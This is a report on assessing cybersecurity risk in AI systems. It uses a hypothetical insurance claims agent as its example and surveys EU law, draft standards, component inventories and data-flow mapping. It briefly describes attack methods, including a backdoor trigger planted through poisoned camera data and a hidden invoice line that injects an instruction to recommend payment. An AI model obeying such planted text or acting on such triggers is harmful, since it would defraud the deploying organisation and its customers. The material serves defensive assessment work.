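# Cybersecurity risk assessment of AI systems and their components

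## What a cybersecurity risk assessment of an AI system covers

A cybersecurity risk assessment is a structured study of what could go wrong in a computer system, how likely each problem is, how much harm it would do, and what the owner should do about it. Much of the work is the same for an AI system as for other software, because an AI system uses the same kinds of servers and databases and fails in many of the same ways. The new risks come from the AI model, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer, and from the other software that people connect to it.

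A hypothetical insurer uses an AI assistant to handle claims. A customer emails a claim with photographs and a repair invoice. A large language model, rented from an outside provider, reads the email and attachments. This kind of model is trained on a great deal of text and produces text in reply. The model can also call tools, which are functions outside the model, to look up the customer's policy, write back to the customer and propose a payment. A human claims handler approves or refuses the payment. Engineers call a system like this an agent because it chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools.

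### The basic terms

Assessors work with a small vocabulary. The examples in the table all concern one possible leak from the claims assistant.

| Term | Meaning | In the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Anything that has value to a person or organisation and so needs protection | The customers' medical reports |
| Threat | A possible cause of harm: an attacker, an accident or a failure | A fraudster who wants other people's details for false claims |
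| Vulnerability | A weakness that a threat can exploit or trigger | The policy lookup returns any customer's file, not only the claimant's |
| Likelihood | How probable the harmful event is over a stated period | The chance that a fraudster finds and uses the open lookup within a year |
| Impact | How much harm the event does | Several thousand leaked reports, a fine, lost customers |
| Risk | The combination of likelihood and impact | A leak that is fairly unlikely and very costly |
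| Control | A measure that lowers the likelihood or the impact | A lookup that returns only the claimant's own file |

This report uses "asset" as it is used in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a survey of threats by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The survey sorts the assets of an AI system into six classes: data; models; actors; processes; environment and tools; and "artefacts", such as access lists and data-governance policies. People and companies count as assets because an attacker can reach the system through a data engineer or a cloud provider as well as through the software.

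Threats and vulnerabilities are easy to confuse. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), also an ENISA publication, divides threats into adversarial ones, accidental ones such as a configuration mistake, and environmental ones such as a flood or a power cut. It then lists vulnerability as a fourth type, although a vulnerability is the weakness that the other three act on. The distinction matters in practice because an insurer can close the lookup but can't eliminate fraudsters. The paper also defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker might exploit, which is too narrow for its own list of threats, since a careless employee can cause the same leak by accident.

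One way to estimate the likelihood of a deliberate attack is to ask whether the attacker has the means, the opportunity and a motive, because an attack needs all three. Controls cost money and seldom remove a risk altogether. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and somebody at the insurer has to decide whether to accept it.

Security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can read it. The assistant would break it by emailing one claimant's medical report to another. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct and free of unauthorised changes. A fraudster who changes a €900 repair estimate to €9,000 breaks it. Availability means that the system works when people need it. A flood of bogus claims on the night of a storm can make the system unavailable.

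### The model and the system around it

The AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The AI system is the model together with the data, software, tools, infrastructure and people that make it work in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction. The components it lists are the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the wider software, including any private data or tools that the model can reach. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published with partner agencies from 18 countries, also covers both the weaknesses of single components and the security of the system that joins them.

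The assessment covers the whole system because the harm from an attack depends on what the system allows the model's output to do. Suppose that a dishonest invoice fools the model in the example. If the assistant can only draft a summary for the claims handler, the insurer gets a bad summary, but if it can propose payments and write to customers, the insurer may end up with a false payment and a letter confirming it. No test of the model alone could reveal this difference, because the model is identical in both cases.

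A risk assessment also covers ordinary attacks on the surrounding infrastructure. Polemi and Praça cited a 2022 survey of 139 industrial machine-learning practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, in which most of the attacks that respondents identified targeted general computing infrastructure. Attacks on the models themselves were rare, with evasion at 2.1 per cent and poisoning at 1.4 per cent. If those are shares of respondents, they amount to about three people and two. The survey could count only attacks that people had noticed, and it is too old to be much use for assessing language models with tools. It is still a good reason not to limit an assessment to attacks on models.

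The cybersecurity of AI is also distinct from the use of AI in cybersecurity. In 2020, ENISA separated three subjects: protecting AI systems, using AI to defend other systems, and using AI maliciously. NIST's preliminary draft of a *Cyber AI Profile* (December 2025) makes a similar division under the headings Secure, Defend and Thwart. A risk assessment of the claims assistant belongs to the first subject, but the subjects overlap a little. ANSSI left AI-assisted attack and defence out of its analysis, yet noted that AI already lowers the expertise that an attack requires. An assessor can account for this by giving a higher likelihood to attacks that AI has made easier.

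### Four classes of attack

In a **poisoning** attack, the attacker alters the training data or the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) so that the model later responds wrongly, either to everything or only to inputs the attacker has prepared. ENISA described a surveillance camera whose training data include images that contain a certain pixel pattern and are falsely labeled "policeman". The attacker, wearing a T-shirt with that pattern, can then carry a gun past the camera without raising an alarm.

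**Evasion.** The attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Vassilev and colleagues cited the well-known cases in which altered stop signs were misclassified as speed-limit signs. To defraud the insurer, someone might alter a photograph of an undamaged car so that an image model detects a dent.

In an **extraction** attack, the attacker recovers confidential material from the system, such as the model's parameters, its configuration or pieces of its training data. Polemi and Praça called this "model or data disclosure". If the provider had trained the model on old claims, an attacker might obtain another person's claim by querying the model repeatedly.

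**Prompt injection** is an attack in which someone writes text that a language model treats as instructions. The attacker can type the text in directly or plant it in content that the model reads later, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, an attacker could add a line in tiny white letters to a repair invoice, instructing the assistant to recommend full payment. Vassilev and colleagues listed the indirect form under violations of availability, integrity and privacy, so an assessor needs to consider it under all three.

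### ENISA's threat lists of 2020 and 2023

ENISA's 2020 list has 74 threats in eight categories: deliberate abuse, eavesdropping and hijacking, physical attacks, unintentional damage, failures, outages, disasters, and legal threats. Some threats appear more than once because they can be deliberate or accidental. For instance, scarce training data is listed under both abuse and failures. The list covers threats to cloud services and networks only briefly, and ENISA refers readers to its other surveys for those.

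Several of the 74 entries involve no hacker, including "lack of documentation" and "vendor lock-in", which means dependence on a single supplier with no realistic alternative. ENISA itself doubted whether vendor lock-in was a cybersecurity threat. But transparency, explainability and accountability are not on the list. ENISA treated them as properties that suffer when an attack succeeds. For example, it said that damage to integrity harms accountability because it becomes harder to attribute verified actions to whoever performed them.

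In 2023, Polemi and Praça wrote that a risk assessment for AI must go beyond technical and physical threats to include others from the EU's AI Act. The Act was still a proposal then, and its Article 15 now sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. Their examples of these further threats were "loss of transparency, loss of interpretability, loss of managing bias and loss of accountability". "Loss of managing bias" presumably means losing the ability to control bias. They described bias, unfairness and lack of interpretability as social threats, which depend on how people behave around the system and can change during its life. They also called for the assessment to cover more kinds of impact, including fairness and explainability.

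Neither ENISA's 2020 list nor the five main machine-learning threats in its 2023 framework include prompt injection. An insurer that used only these lists would miss the attack most relevant to its claims assistant. Threat lists go out of date, even with the broader categories used in 2023.

### Interpretability and interoperability

The 2023 list uses the word "interpretability", which is easy to misread as the largely unrelated term "interoperability".

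Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. It is poor when, for example, the assistant recommends refusing a claim and nobody can work out whether the policy wording or a smudge on the invoice led to that recommendation. Interpretability differs from transparency, which is how much the people concerned can learn about what the system is, what it does and why. The insurer could improve transparency by telling every customer that an AI system reads their claims, without understanding the model any better.

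Interoperability is the ability of components from different makers to exchange data and act on it with the same meaning and the same security assumptions. Meanings differ if, for example, the insurer's document reader writes "1.250" for one thousand two hundred and fifty euros and the payment tool reads it as one euro and twenty-five cents. Differences in security assumptions are harder to spot. The document reader might mark customer text as untrusted, but the connection to the model might have no field for the mark and drop it. The model then receives the text without the warning, even though each component works as its maker intended.

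Polemi and Praça's framework does not include interoperability among its four losses, but mentions it elsewhere, for instance in describing connected medical devices as weak in interoperability, security and resilience. An assessment needs to cover both interoperability and interpretability because the assessor has to look for them in different places. A connection can drop the warning from an interpretable model, and components that exchange data flawlessly can still produce answers that nobody can explain. The problems can also compound if an attacker gets in through the interoperability gap and poor interpretability then keeps the insurer from finding out how.

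### Threats, or conditions that make threats worse?

ENISA's own publications differ on whether loss of transparency is a cybersecurity threat. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), published three months before Polemi and Praça's framework, distinguishes a narrow scope for the cybersecurity of AI from a broad one. The narrow scope covers protection against attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability throughout the system's life. The broad scope also includes trustworthiness features such as data quality, human oversight, explainability, transparency and traceability. The report adopts the narrow scope, with the proviso that these features support security. For example, oversight helps people notice abnormal behaviour caused by a cyberattack.

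ANSSI said that opacity makes an AI system harder to secure, because people struggle to find the root cause of an error or investigate an incident. The agency did not list opacity among its main risk scenarios.

Polemi and Praça argued that if an AI system ought to be explainable and accountable, then events that compromise those characteristics are threats to it. That seems right, but a loss of accountability is the result of such an event, and the assessment still needs to name the event itself. Assessors usually list a thief or a misdirected email as the threat and record the loss of confidentiality as the impact. Similarly, the threat behind a loss of accountability might be an employee who deletes the logs, or a contract that leaves nobody responsible for the payment tool.

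The choice changes what the insurer writes in its risk register, the list of identified risks with their estimates, owners and treatment. A threat gets its own line, while a condition raises the likelihood or impact on other lines. An assessor who records the same problem both ways may count the same harm twice. Recording it only as a condition can leave out harm that involves no attacker. For example, a customer who cannot find out why the assistant turned down a claim, and so cannot contest the decision, has been harmed, but a register built only around attacks has no place for that harm. A separate line needs an estimate, however, and Polemi and Praça acknowledged that measuring AI threats would require a widely accepted scale that had yet to be developed. The insurer can choose differently for transparency, interpretability and accountability.

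### The steps of an assessment

ENISA's 2020 method has five steps, from setting security objectives to identifying vulnerabilities, and stops before any estimate of risk. Polemi and Praça described two phases that go further: analysis, which ends with a risk level for each threat to each asset, and management, in which the organisation chooses controls and decides which risks to accept. They also wanted the assessment to continue throughout the system's life. Together, with testing added, these give the following order of work:

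1. Set the security objectives, and find out which laws and standards apply.
2. Draw the boundary of the system and list its components.
3. Trace the connections between components, and mark where data or instructions cross between parties that the organisation trusts to different degrees.
4. Identify the threats and vulnerabilities, including those that appear only when components work together.
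5. Test the components, then the whole system.
6. Estimate the likelihood and impact of each harmful event.
7. Choose controls, and have a named person accept the residual risk.
8. Repeat the work when the system, its suppliers or the threats change.

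## Laws and standards to assess against

The EU's technology laws state only in general terms what the organisations they cover must achieve, and standards bodies write the technical detail. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the European Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity, and a standard that confers it is a harmonised standard.

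Duties also depend on an organisation's role. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The insurer is both provider and deployer if it builds the claims assistant around a rented model, but only a deployer if it buys the assistant ready-made.

### The AI Act: Articles 9 and 15

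Articles 9 and 15 apply only to high-risk AI systems, and the provider must meet their requirements. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). Others are high-risk because of their purpose, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness (Annex III). Annex III's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so an assistant that handles car-repair claims is probably not high-risk. It would become high-risk if the insurer also used it to set health premiums. Until then, the insurer can use Articles 9 and 15 as a voluntary standard, but it must still obey data protection law and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems and suppliers.

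Article 9, the general rule on risk management, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and judge the residual risk acceptable. The provider also has to test the system and repeat the process throughout the system's life. Article 9 is concerned with harm to people, so a fraudulent payout of €9,000 is hardly a risk it covers, although any insurer would include it in its risk register.

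Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life (official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). Paragraph 4 requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires the system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The list omits prompt injection, but the general wording covers it, since an invoice that instructs the assistant to recommend payment is an attempt to alter the system's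 outputs.

Recital 76, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that attackers can exploit the system's other digital assets or the underlying ICT infrastructure (the ordinary servers, networks and software), so providers should take that infrastructure into account "as appropriate". A recital explains the law and is not strictly binding, but an assessor who ignored this one would miss the most common attacks.

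None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Delays in producing standards were one of the main reasons. Under the amendment, machinery makers will instead face corresponding requirements through the EU's machinery law.

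If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules take effect for its type, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system built on a rented model may lose this exemption, because the model's provider may replace the model within months and it is unclear whether that counts as a significant change in the system's design.

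### A requirement on the system as a whole

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), by the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, explains what Article 15 means for an assessor. Its central principle is that the provider must secure the whole system, and that Article 15 sets no separate test for the model or any other component. The report was based on the proposal for the Act, but the final article still addresses systems.

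The other principles follow from this one. The provider needs a security risk assessment that starts from the design of the system, because only the design shows where an attack could do harm. The work has to be continuous and combine established security practice with controls specific to AI. The Centre also acknowledged that current methods for securing models have limits. A system can still comply if controls elsewhere reduce the risk. For example, if the model in the claims assistant sometimes follows instructions in a hostile invoice, the insurer can cap the payments it proposes, restrict the policy lookup to the claimant's own file and have a claims handler approve each payment.

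The principle can also count against a provider. Evidence that the document reader and the model are each secure does not show that the system is secure if the connection between them drops the warning on customer text. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre warned that controls outside the model will not always be enough. For some high-risk systems that use emerging AI techniques, compliance may not be feasible, which presumably means nobody could lawfully sell them.

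The Act regulates some models directly. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025. The insurer renting such a model still has to assess what it has connected to it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU, with or without AI. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, an unofficial copy of the law. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The first supporting standard came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First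 European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

Article 13 of this law requires the manufacturer to assess the cybersecurity risks of the whole product, taking into account its intended purpose, its foreseeable use and the environment it will run in. The manufacturer must use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance, and keep the assessment up to date during the support period. The law would bind the companies that sell the insurer its document reader and payment software, and the insurer could ask them how their products meet it. It would not bind the insurer for an assistant it builds for its own use, because that assistant is not a product on the market.

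A high-risk AI system can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. If the system and its manufacturer's processes meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers them. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council copied this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make it easier to find.

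This shortcut does not cover accuracy or robustness, which the provider must establish separately. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77* page, the manufacturer's Cyber Resilience Act assessment of a high-risk AI system should also consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Product-security teams rarely have to assess fundamental rights, so the combined assessment may need people from outside the team.

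### The draft standard prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282) is the draft European standard meant to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two standards bodies, to write the Act's standards. They released the draft for comment in May 2026, and the German edition, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), gave 15 July as the deadline for comments in Germany. The catalogue entry lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. As of December 2026, the text is still a draft and confers no presumption of conformity.

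Under the draft, a provider first describes the circumstances in which the system operates and its assets, then identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. For each class of attack in Article 15(5), the draft has separate requirements for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. It uses "measure" for what most security frameworks call a control, and "control" only for a measure that contains the consequences of an attack. The results feed into the provider's wider risk management, which is covered by a separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228.

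prEN 18282 would apply to high-risk systems, but other organisations can use it too, so the insurer could adopt it for the claims assistant. The insurer should not rely on it alone, because the draft expressly excludes conventional cybersecurity for the supporting infrastructure, which Recital 76 includes. A provider that followed only this standard could still lose its training data through a stolen password.

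Coverage of language models is also thin. The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, which ENISA's earlier lists did not include. But in the table of contents, measures against the five older classes of attack take up pages 24 to 35, while threats to generative AI models get about one page. Page counts are a crude guide to quality, but someone assessing an agent that reads customers' emails will need more help than one page is likely to offer.

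The draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but it relies heavily on the judgement of the provider and of whoever reads the justification.

### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard is voluntary. Following it brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the standards that support the Act.

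It has 13 principles, covering design through disposal, and it lists the groups mainly responsible for each. "Developers" create or adapt a model or system, "system operators" embed and maintain it, and "data custodians" control the data. An insurer that builds its own assistant is both a developer and a system operator, and probably a data custodian too.

Under Principle 3, on evaluating threats, developers and system operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". They must revisit the analysis whenever someone adds or changes a setting, at any stage of the system's life. Developers must also manage the risk from unneeded functions, such as a model's ability to read images in a system that uses only text. If developers find a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell the system operators, who need the information for their own threat analysis. The principle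 also includes a warning that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after controls are in place.

Other provisions help in assessing connected components. Organisations must keep an inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them. Where an AI system interacts with other systems, developers and operators must assess the risk of each permission and grant only those the AI system needs. For the claims assistant, that would mean asking why the model can open any policy file when it handles one claim at a time.

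### NIST and ISO/IEC documents

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* (IR 8596) applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It groups security outcomes under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), with risk assessment under "identify". It covers the organisation and its AI systems, not just the model. The preliminary draft of December 2025 is voluntary guidance.

The profile describes outcomes, and NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) are meant to help organisations choose controls to achieve them. An overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, adapted to a particular use. The August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for five cases: using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The claims assistant fits the single-agent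 case. US federal agencies must apply controls from SP 800-53, while other organisations can choose to. Both projects began as drafts for comment, so an assessor should record which version they used.

The ISO/IEC 27000 series is older and deals with information security in general. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security, and outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. A certificate covers only the part of the organisation it names, so an insurer can hold one for its head-office systems even if nobody has examined the claims assistant. The standard requires a risk assessment that uses consistent criteria, examines losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and gives every risk an owner. ISO/IEC 27005 explains how to do this, either by starting from possible events or by working through the assets one at a time. Neither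 standard was written for AI. ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, is meant to fill that gap, but CEN-CENELEC still cited it as a draft in May 2026.

### The legal criticism of Article 15

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argued that Article 15 draws the line between robustness and cybersecurity in the wrong place. Paragraph 4 covers accidental causes of failure under robustness, and paragraph 5 covers deliberate ones under cybersecurity. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, however, defines cybersecurity to include both. This makes it unclear which definition governs when a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act is used as evidence of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as Article 42(2) of the AI Act allows. The drafting history suggests an oversight, because the ethics guidelines on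 which the AI Act draws had put resilience to attack under robustness, and Recital 27 still does.

The division is also artificial in practice. Suppose again that the insurer's payment tool misreads "1.250" as one euro and twenty-five cents. This is a robustness problem if an honest customer's invoice triggers the mistake, but a cybersecurity problem if a fraudster deliberately uses a number format that causes an overpayment. The wording "unauthorised third parties" also leaves some doubt about whether it covers dishonest employees, who act deliberately but are not obviously third parties.

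Article 15 places both duties on the same provider for the same system, so a failure that falls outside one paragraph should fall under the other. A certificate also counts only as far as it covers the requirements of Article 15, as Nolte and colleagues noted. This resolves most of the concern about the Act itself, but it helps less when a provider relies on prEN 18282, which supports only paragraph 5. The assessor can avoid the problem by recording the weakness once and listing both the accident and the attack as threats to it.

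They also object that the Act regulates systems, whereas most machine-learning research on robustness tests models, so a provider may struggle to find measurement methods that fit the legal requirement. They add that Article 15 does not explain what role accuracy plays in measuring robustness and cybersecurity, and that it leaves "lifecycle" and "consistent" performance undefined. Defenders can answer that EU product law deliberately puts broad requirements in the law and precise ones in standards that experts can revise, though this assumes that the standards exist and are good. The Joint Research Centre's approach also helps with the first objection, since controls around a model can compensate for what nobody can prove about it.

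### Can assessors trust the standards and certificates?

Most of the standards are not yet final. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that the two bodies adopted to develop standards faster. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they can publish it without a formal vote. They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a flaw that a reviewer points out could remain in the text that companies use to demonstrate compliance.

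Critics also object that outsiders cannot see who writes the standards. According to the European Ombudsman, one complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the joint AI committee and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. A different working group of the same committee is responsible for prEN 18282. The complainant argued that a process with this much legal weight must respect transparency and rights of participation. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the issue of transparency with the Commission in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

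CEN-CENELEC responded to concerns about the faster procedure by saying that the procedure is temporary and that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. This response has some merit, since without standards each provider would have to interpret Article 15 alone, and an imperfect public text is at least open to criticism. But people can comment on a draft without knowing whose employees wrote it.

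Certificates are also open to doubt because the checks behind them vary. Most Annex III providers assess their own systems. For AI in regulated products, the assessment can be done by a notified body, an independent organisation that authorities approve to check products. The European Parliament and Council allowed notified bodies approved under existing product laws to assess whether products meet the AI requirements too, and gave them until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act. A notified body may have little experience of attacks on models even if it has long experience of medical devices.

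However, the amendment allows this only if the earlier approval included certain checks on the body's independence and competence. For cybersecurity certificates, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 already requires national certification authorities to review one another's work, and so would the proposed law described on the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* page, so that standards are equivalent across the EU. But these reviews examine the authorities, not each certified system. An assessor should still check what a certificate covers, who did the checking and which version of the system they saw, and then test whatever the certificate leaves out.

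### Which instruments an organisation needs

For the claims assistant, EN 304 223 is the best starting point because it is finished, covers the whole system and suits an organisation that both builds and operates the system. The insurer can take its risk assessment method from ISO/IEC 27005 and use prEN 18282 as a checklist of AI-specific attacks. A drawback of using several frameworks is that their terms and categories do not match exactly.

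| Organisation | Law to check first | Useful standards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Company that builds an AI system for its own use, not high-risk | Data protection and sector law | EN 304 223; ISO/IEC 27001 and 27005; prEN 18282 as a checklist |
| Deployer that buys a finished AI system | Data protection and sector law; the AI Act's deployer duties if the system is high-risk | The system-operator provisions of EN 304 223; ISO/IEC 27001 |
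| Provider of a high-risk system under Annex III | Articles 9 and 15 from 2 December 2027; the Cyber Resilience Act if the system is a product it covers | prEN 18282 and prEN 18228, once final; EN 304 223 until then |
| Maker of an Annex I product with high-risk AI | The product's own safety law; Articles 9 and 15 from 2 August 2028, except where sector law takes their place; the Cyber Resilience Act where it applies | prEN 18282 and prEN 18228, once final; the product's own security standards |
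| Seller of other software or hardware | Cyber Resilience Act, with most duties from 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act standards as they appear; EN 304 223 for any AI |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The AI Act's rules for such models, including Article 55 if the model has systemic risk | The developer provisions of EN 304 223; the COSAiS overlay for developers |
| US federal agency | Federal security rules, which require controls from SP 800-53 | Cyber AI Profile; COSAiS overlays |

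## Setting the boundary and listing the components

Whichever standards the insurer follows, it first has to decide what counts as part of the claims assistant. The boundary needs to include the payment system, but an assessment of the whole company would be too large to finish.

A workable rule is to include any component that could cause the assistant to pay the wrong person, leak a customer's file or stop working if an attacker controlled it or it failed. This rule includes the customer database, even though it is much older than the assistant, and excludes the payroll system unless it shares an administrator's password with something inside the boundary.

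A component can belong on the list even if the insurer does not own it. A vendor runs the language model on its own machines, where the insurer cannot inspect it, but the model stays on the list because the insurer still chooses what to send to it and what to do with the reply. The list also includes a note of the insurer's assumptions about the model, such as that the vendor deletes each claim after 30 days.

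The insurer can avoid missing suppliers by using the three pillars of the AI supply chain that ANSSI described in February 2025: computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. Different companies may supply each pillar, and some are much better at security than others. For the claims assistant, computing capacity means the vendor's data centre and the insurer's own servers. The models and libraries include the open-source code that the insurer's engineers built on. The data include customer records and the vendor's training data, which the insurer may know very little about. The pillars do not include people, because ANSSI dealt with human failures separately, so a list based only on the pillars would omit the claims handler.

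### The ten components

For the rest of the assessment, the claims assistant has ten components.

| Component | What it does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Email gateway | Receives claims, turns attachments into text, sends letters | Software version; accepted file types; who can send in the insurer's name |
| Retrieval index | Stores policies and past letters so that the assistant can search them | Sources; who can add documents; last update |
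| Language model | Reads claims; writes summaries, letters and requests to use tools | Vendor; exact version; place of hosting; what the vendor keeps |
| Orchestrator | Assembles the text for the model, calls it and carries out each step | Libraries; system prompt and its past versions; limit on steps |
| Tool server | Runs the policy lookup, payment proposals and letter sending | Description, permissions and account for each tool |
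| Customer database | Holds policies, claims and medical reports | Kinds of data; accounts with access |
| Payment system | Holds proposed payments until someone approves them, then pays | Payment limits; who can approve |
| Screening model | Checks incoming emails for hidden instructions | Origin; version; training data, if known |
| Log store | Keeps records of what the assistant did | What it records; for how long; who can delete entries |
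| Claims handler | Approves or refuses each payment | Number of people; training; workload; approval limit |

How finely to divide the system is a matter of judgement. Here the document reader counts as part of the email gateway, but it would need its own row if it came from a different supplier.

The system prompt contains the insurer's standing instructions to the model, and the orchestrator sends it with every claim. Changing one sentence can affect every decision, so ETSI recommends that developers log changes to the prompt. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a study of servers that connect models to tools, points out that the model also receives each tool's name and a plain-language description, and that these affect which tools it uses. Developers should therefore log changes to these too, rather than recording only the server's version.

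Accounts and keys are easy to miss because nobody installs them. The tool server reaches the customer database through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and the inventory should include what that account can read. In its draft *Cyber AI Profile*, NIST suggested listing models, APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions. NIST wrote this list for AI used in cyber defence, but it suits the claims assistant as well.

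Every entry also needs a date and a named owner. A vendor can change a hosted model without changing its version name, so the name may not identify the model for long. If the insurer does not know something, it should write "unknown", because readers can't tell whether a blank is deliberate or an oversight.

### AI use that nobody approved

Some AI use will not be in any official inventory. A claims handler might paste a medical report into a public chatbot to get a summary. ANSSI calls this shadow AI, the use of mainstream generative AI without the IT department's approval or oversight. AI can also arrive inside approved software, for example when a supplier adds an assistant to an email program. NIST warned that such features can be hard to identify, especially in third-party products.

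The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 68 per cent of respondents were highly confident that they could see their organisation's AI agents, yet 82 per cent had discovered unknown ones in the past year. Both can be true because a company that searches hard will find more agents and also feel surer of its list. Token Security, a security vendor with an interest in alarming figures, commissioned the survey, which covered 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to The Paypers. In a separate survey with the company Strata, the Alliance found that only 21 per cent of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents.

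IBM studied 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Shadow AI played a part in 43 per cent of security incidents, more than double the previous year's share, according to Cybersecurity Dive. More than two-thirds of the organisations had no governance process to limit it. These findings are a good reason to look for shadow AI, but the insurer can't use them to estimate how likely it is to cause a breach, because every organisation in the sample had suffered one.

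The insurer can search network records, sign-in records and expense claims for AI services, and ask staff what they use. It will get better answers if it does not punish people for being honest. Every service it finds goes on the list, even if it plans to ban it.

### The data-flow diagram

Assessors also draw a data-flow diagram to show how the listed components connect. Shapes represent components and people, and arrows show what passes between them. A dashed line marks each trust boundary, where data or instructions pass between parties or components that the insurer trusts to different degrees.

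A diagram of an agent needs to show more than data flows. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads an agent's source code and maps which parts belong to which agent, where control can pass, and where information can pass. In its example, a research agent can search the web but cannot send email. However, it can hand work to a second agent, which can send emails if each one is approved, and the two agents share a memory. Separate lists of each agent's tools would not reveal this route from a web page to an outgoing email.

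Each connection in the claims assistant carries data, instructions or authority, and often more than one. Data are content for the receiver to read or store. Instructions are requests for the receiver to act. Authority is a permission that the receiver accepts, such as a key or an approval.

Each of the ten components could connect to the nine others, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 possible connections, counting each direction separately. Twenty of these exist, excluding simple confirmations that a message arrived.

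| From | To | What crosses | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email gateway | Orchestrator | Email and text of attachments | Data |
| Email gateway | Retrieval index | Copies of customers' letters | Data |
| Orchestrator | Screening model | Email to check | Data |
| Screening model | Orchestrator | Verdict on the email | Data |
| Orchestrator | Retrieval index | Search terms | Data |
| Retrieval index | Orchestrator | Passages from letters and policies | Data |
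| Orchestrator | Language model | System prompt, tool descriptions, email, passages | Data, instructions |
| Language model | Orchestrator | Summary, draft letter, requests to use tools | Data, instructions |
| Orchestrator | Tool server | Tool requests with the assistant's key | Data, instructions, authority |
| Tool server | Orchestrator | Tool descriptions and results | Data, instructions |
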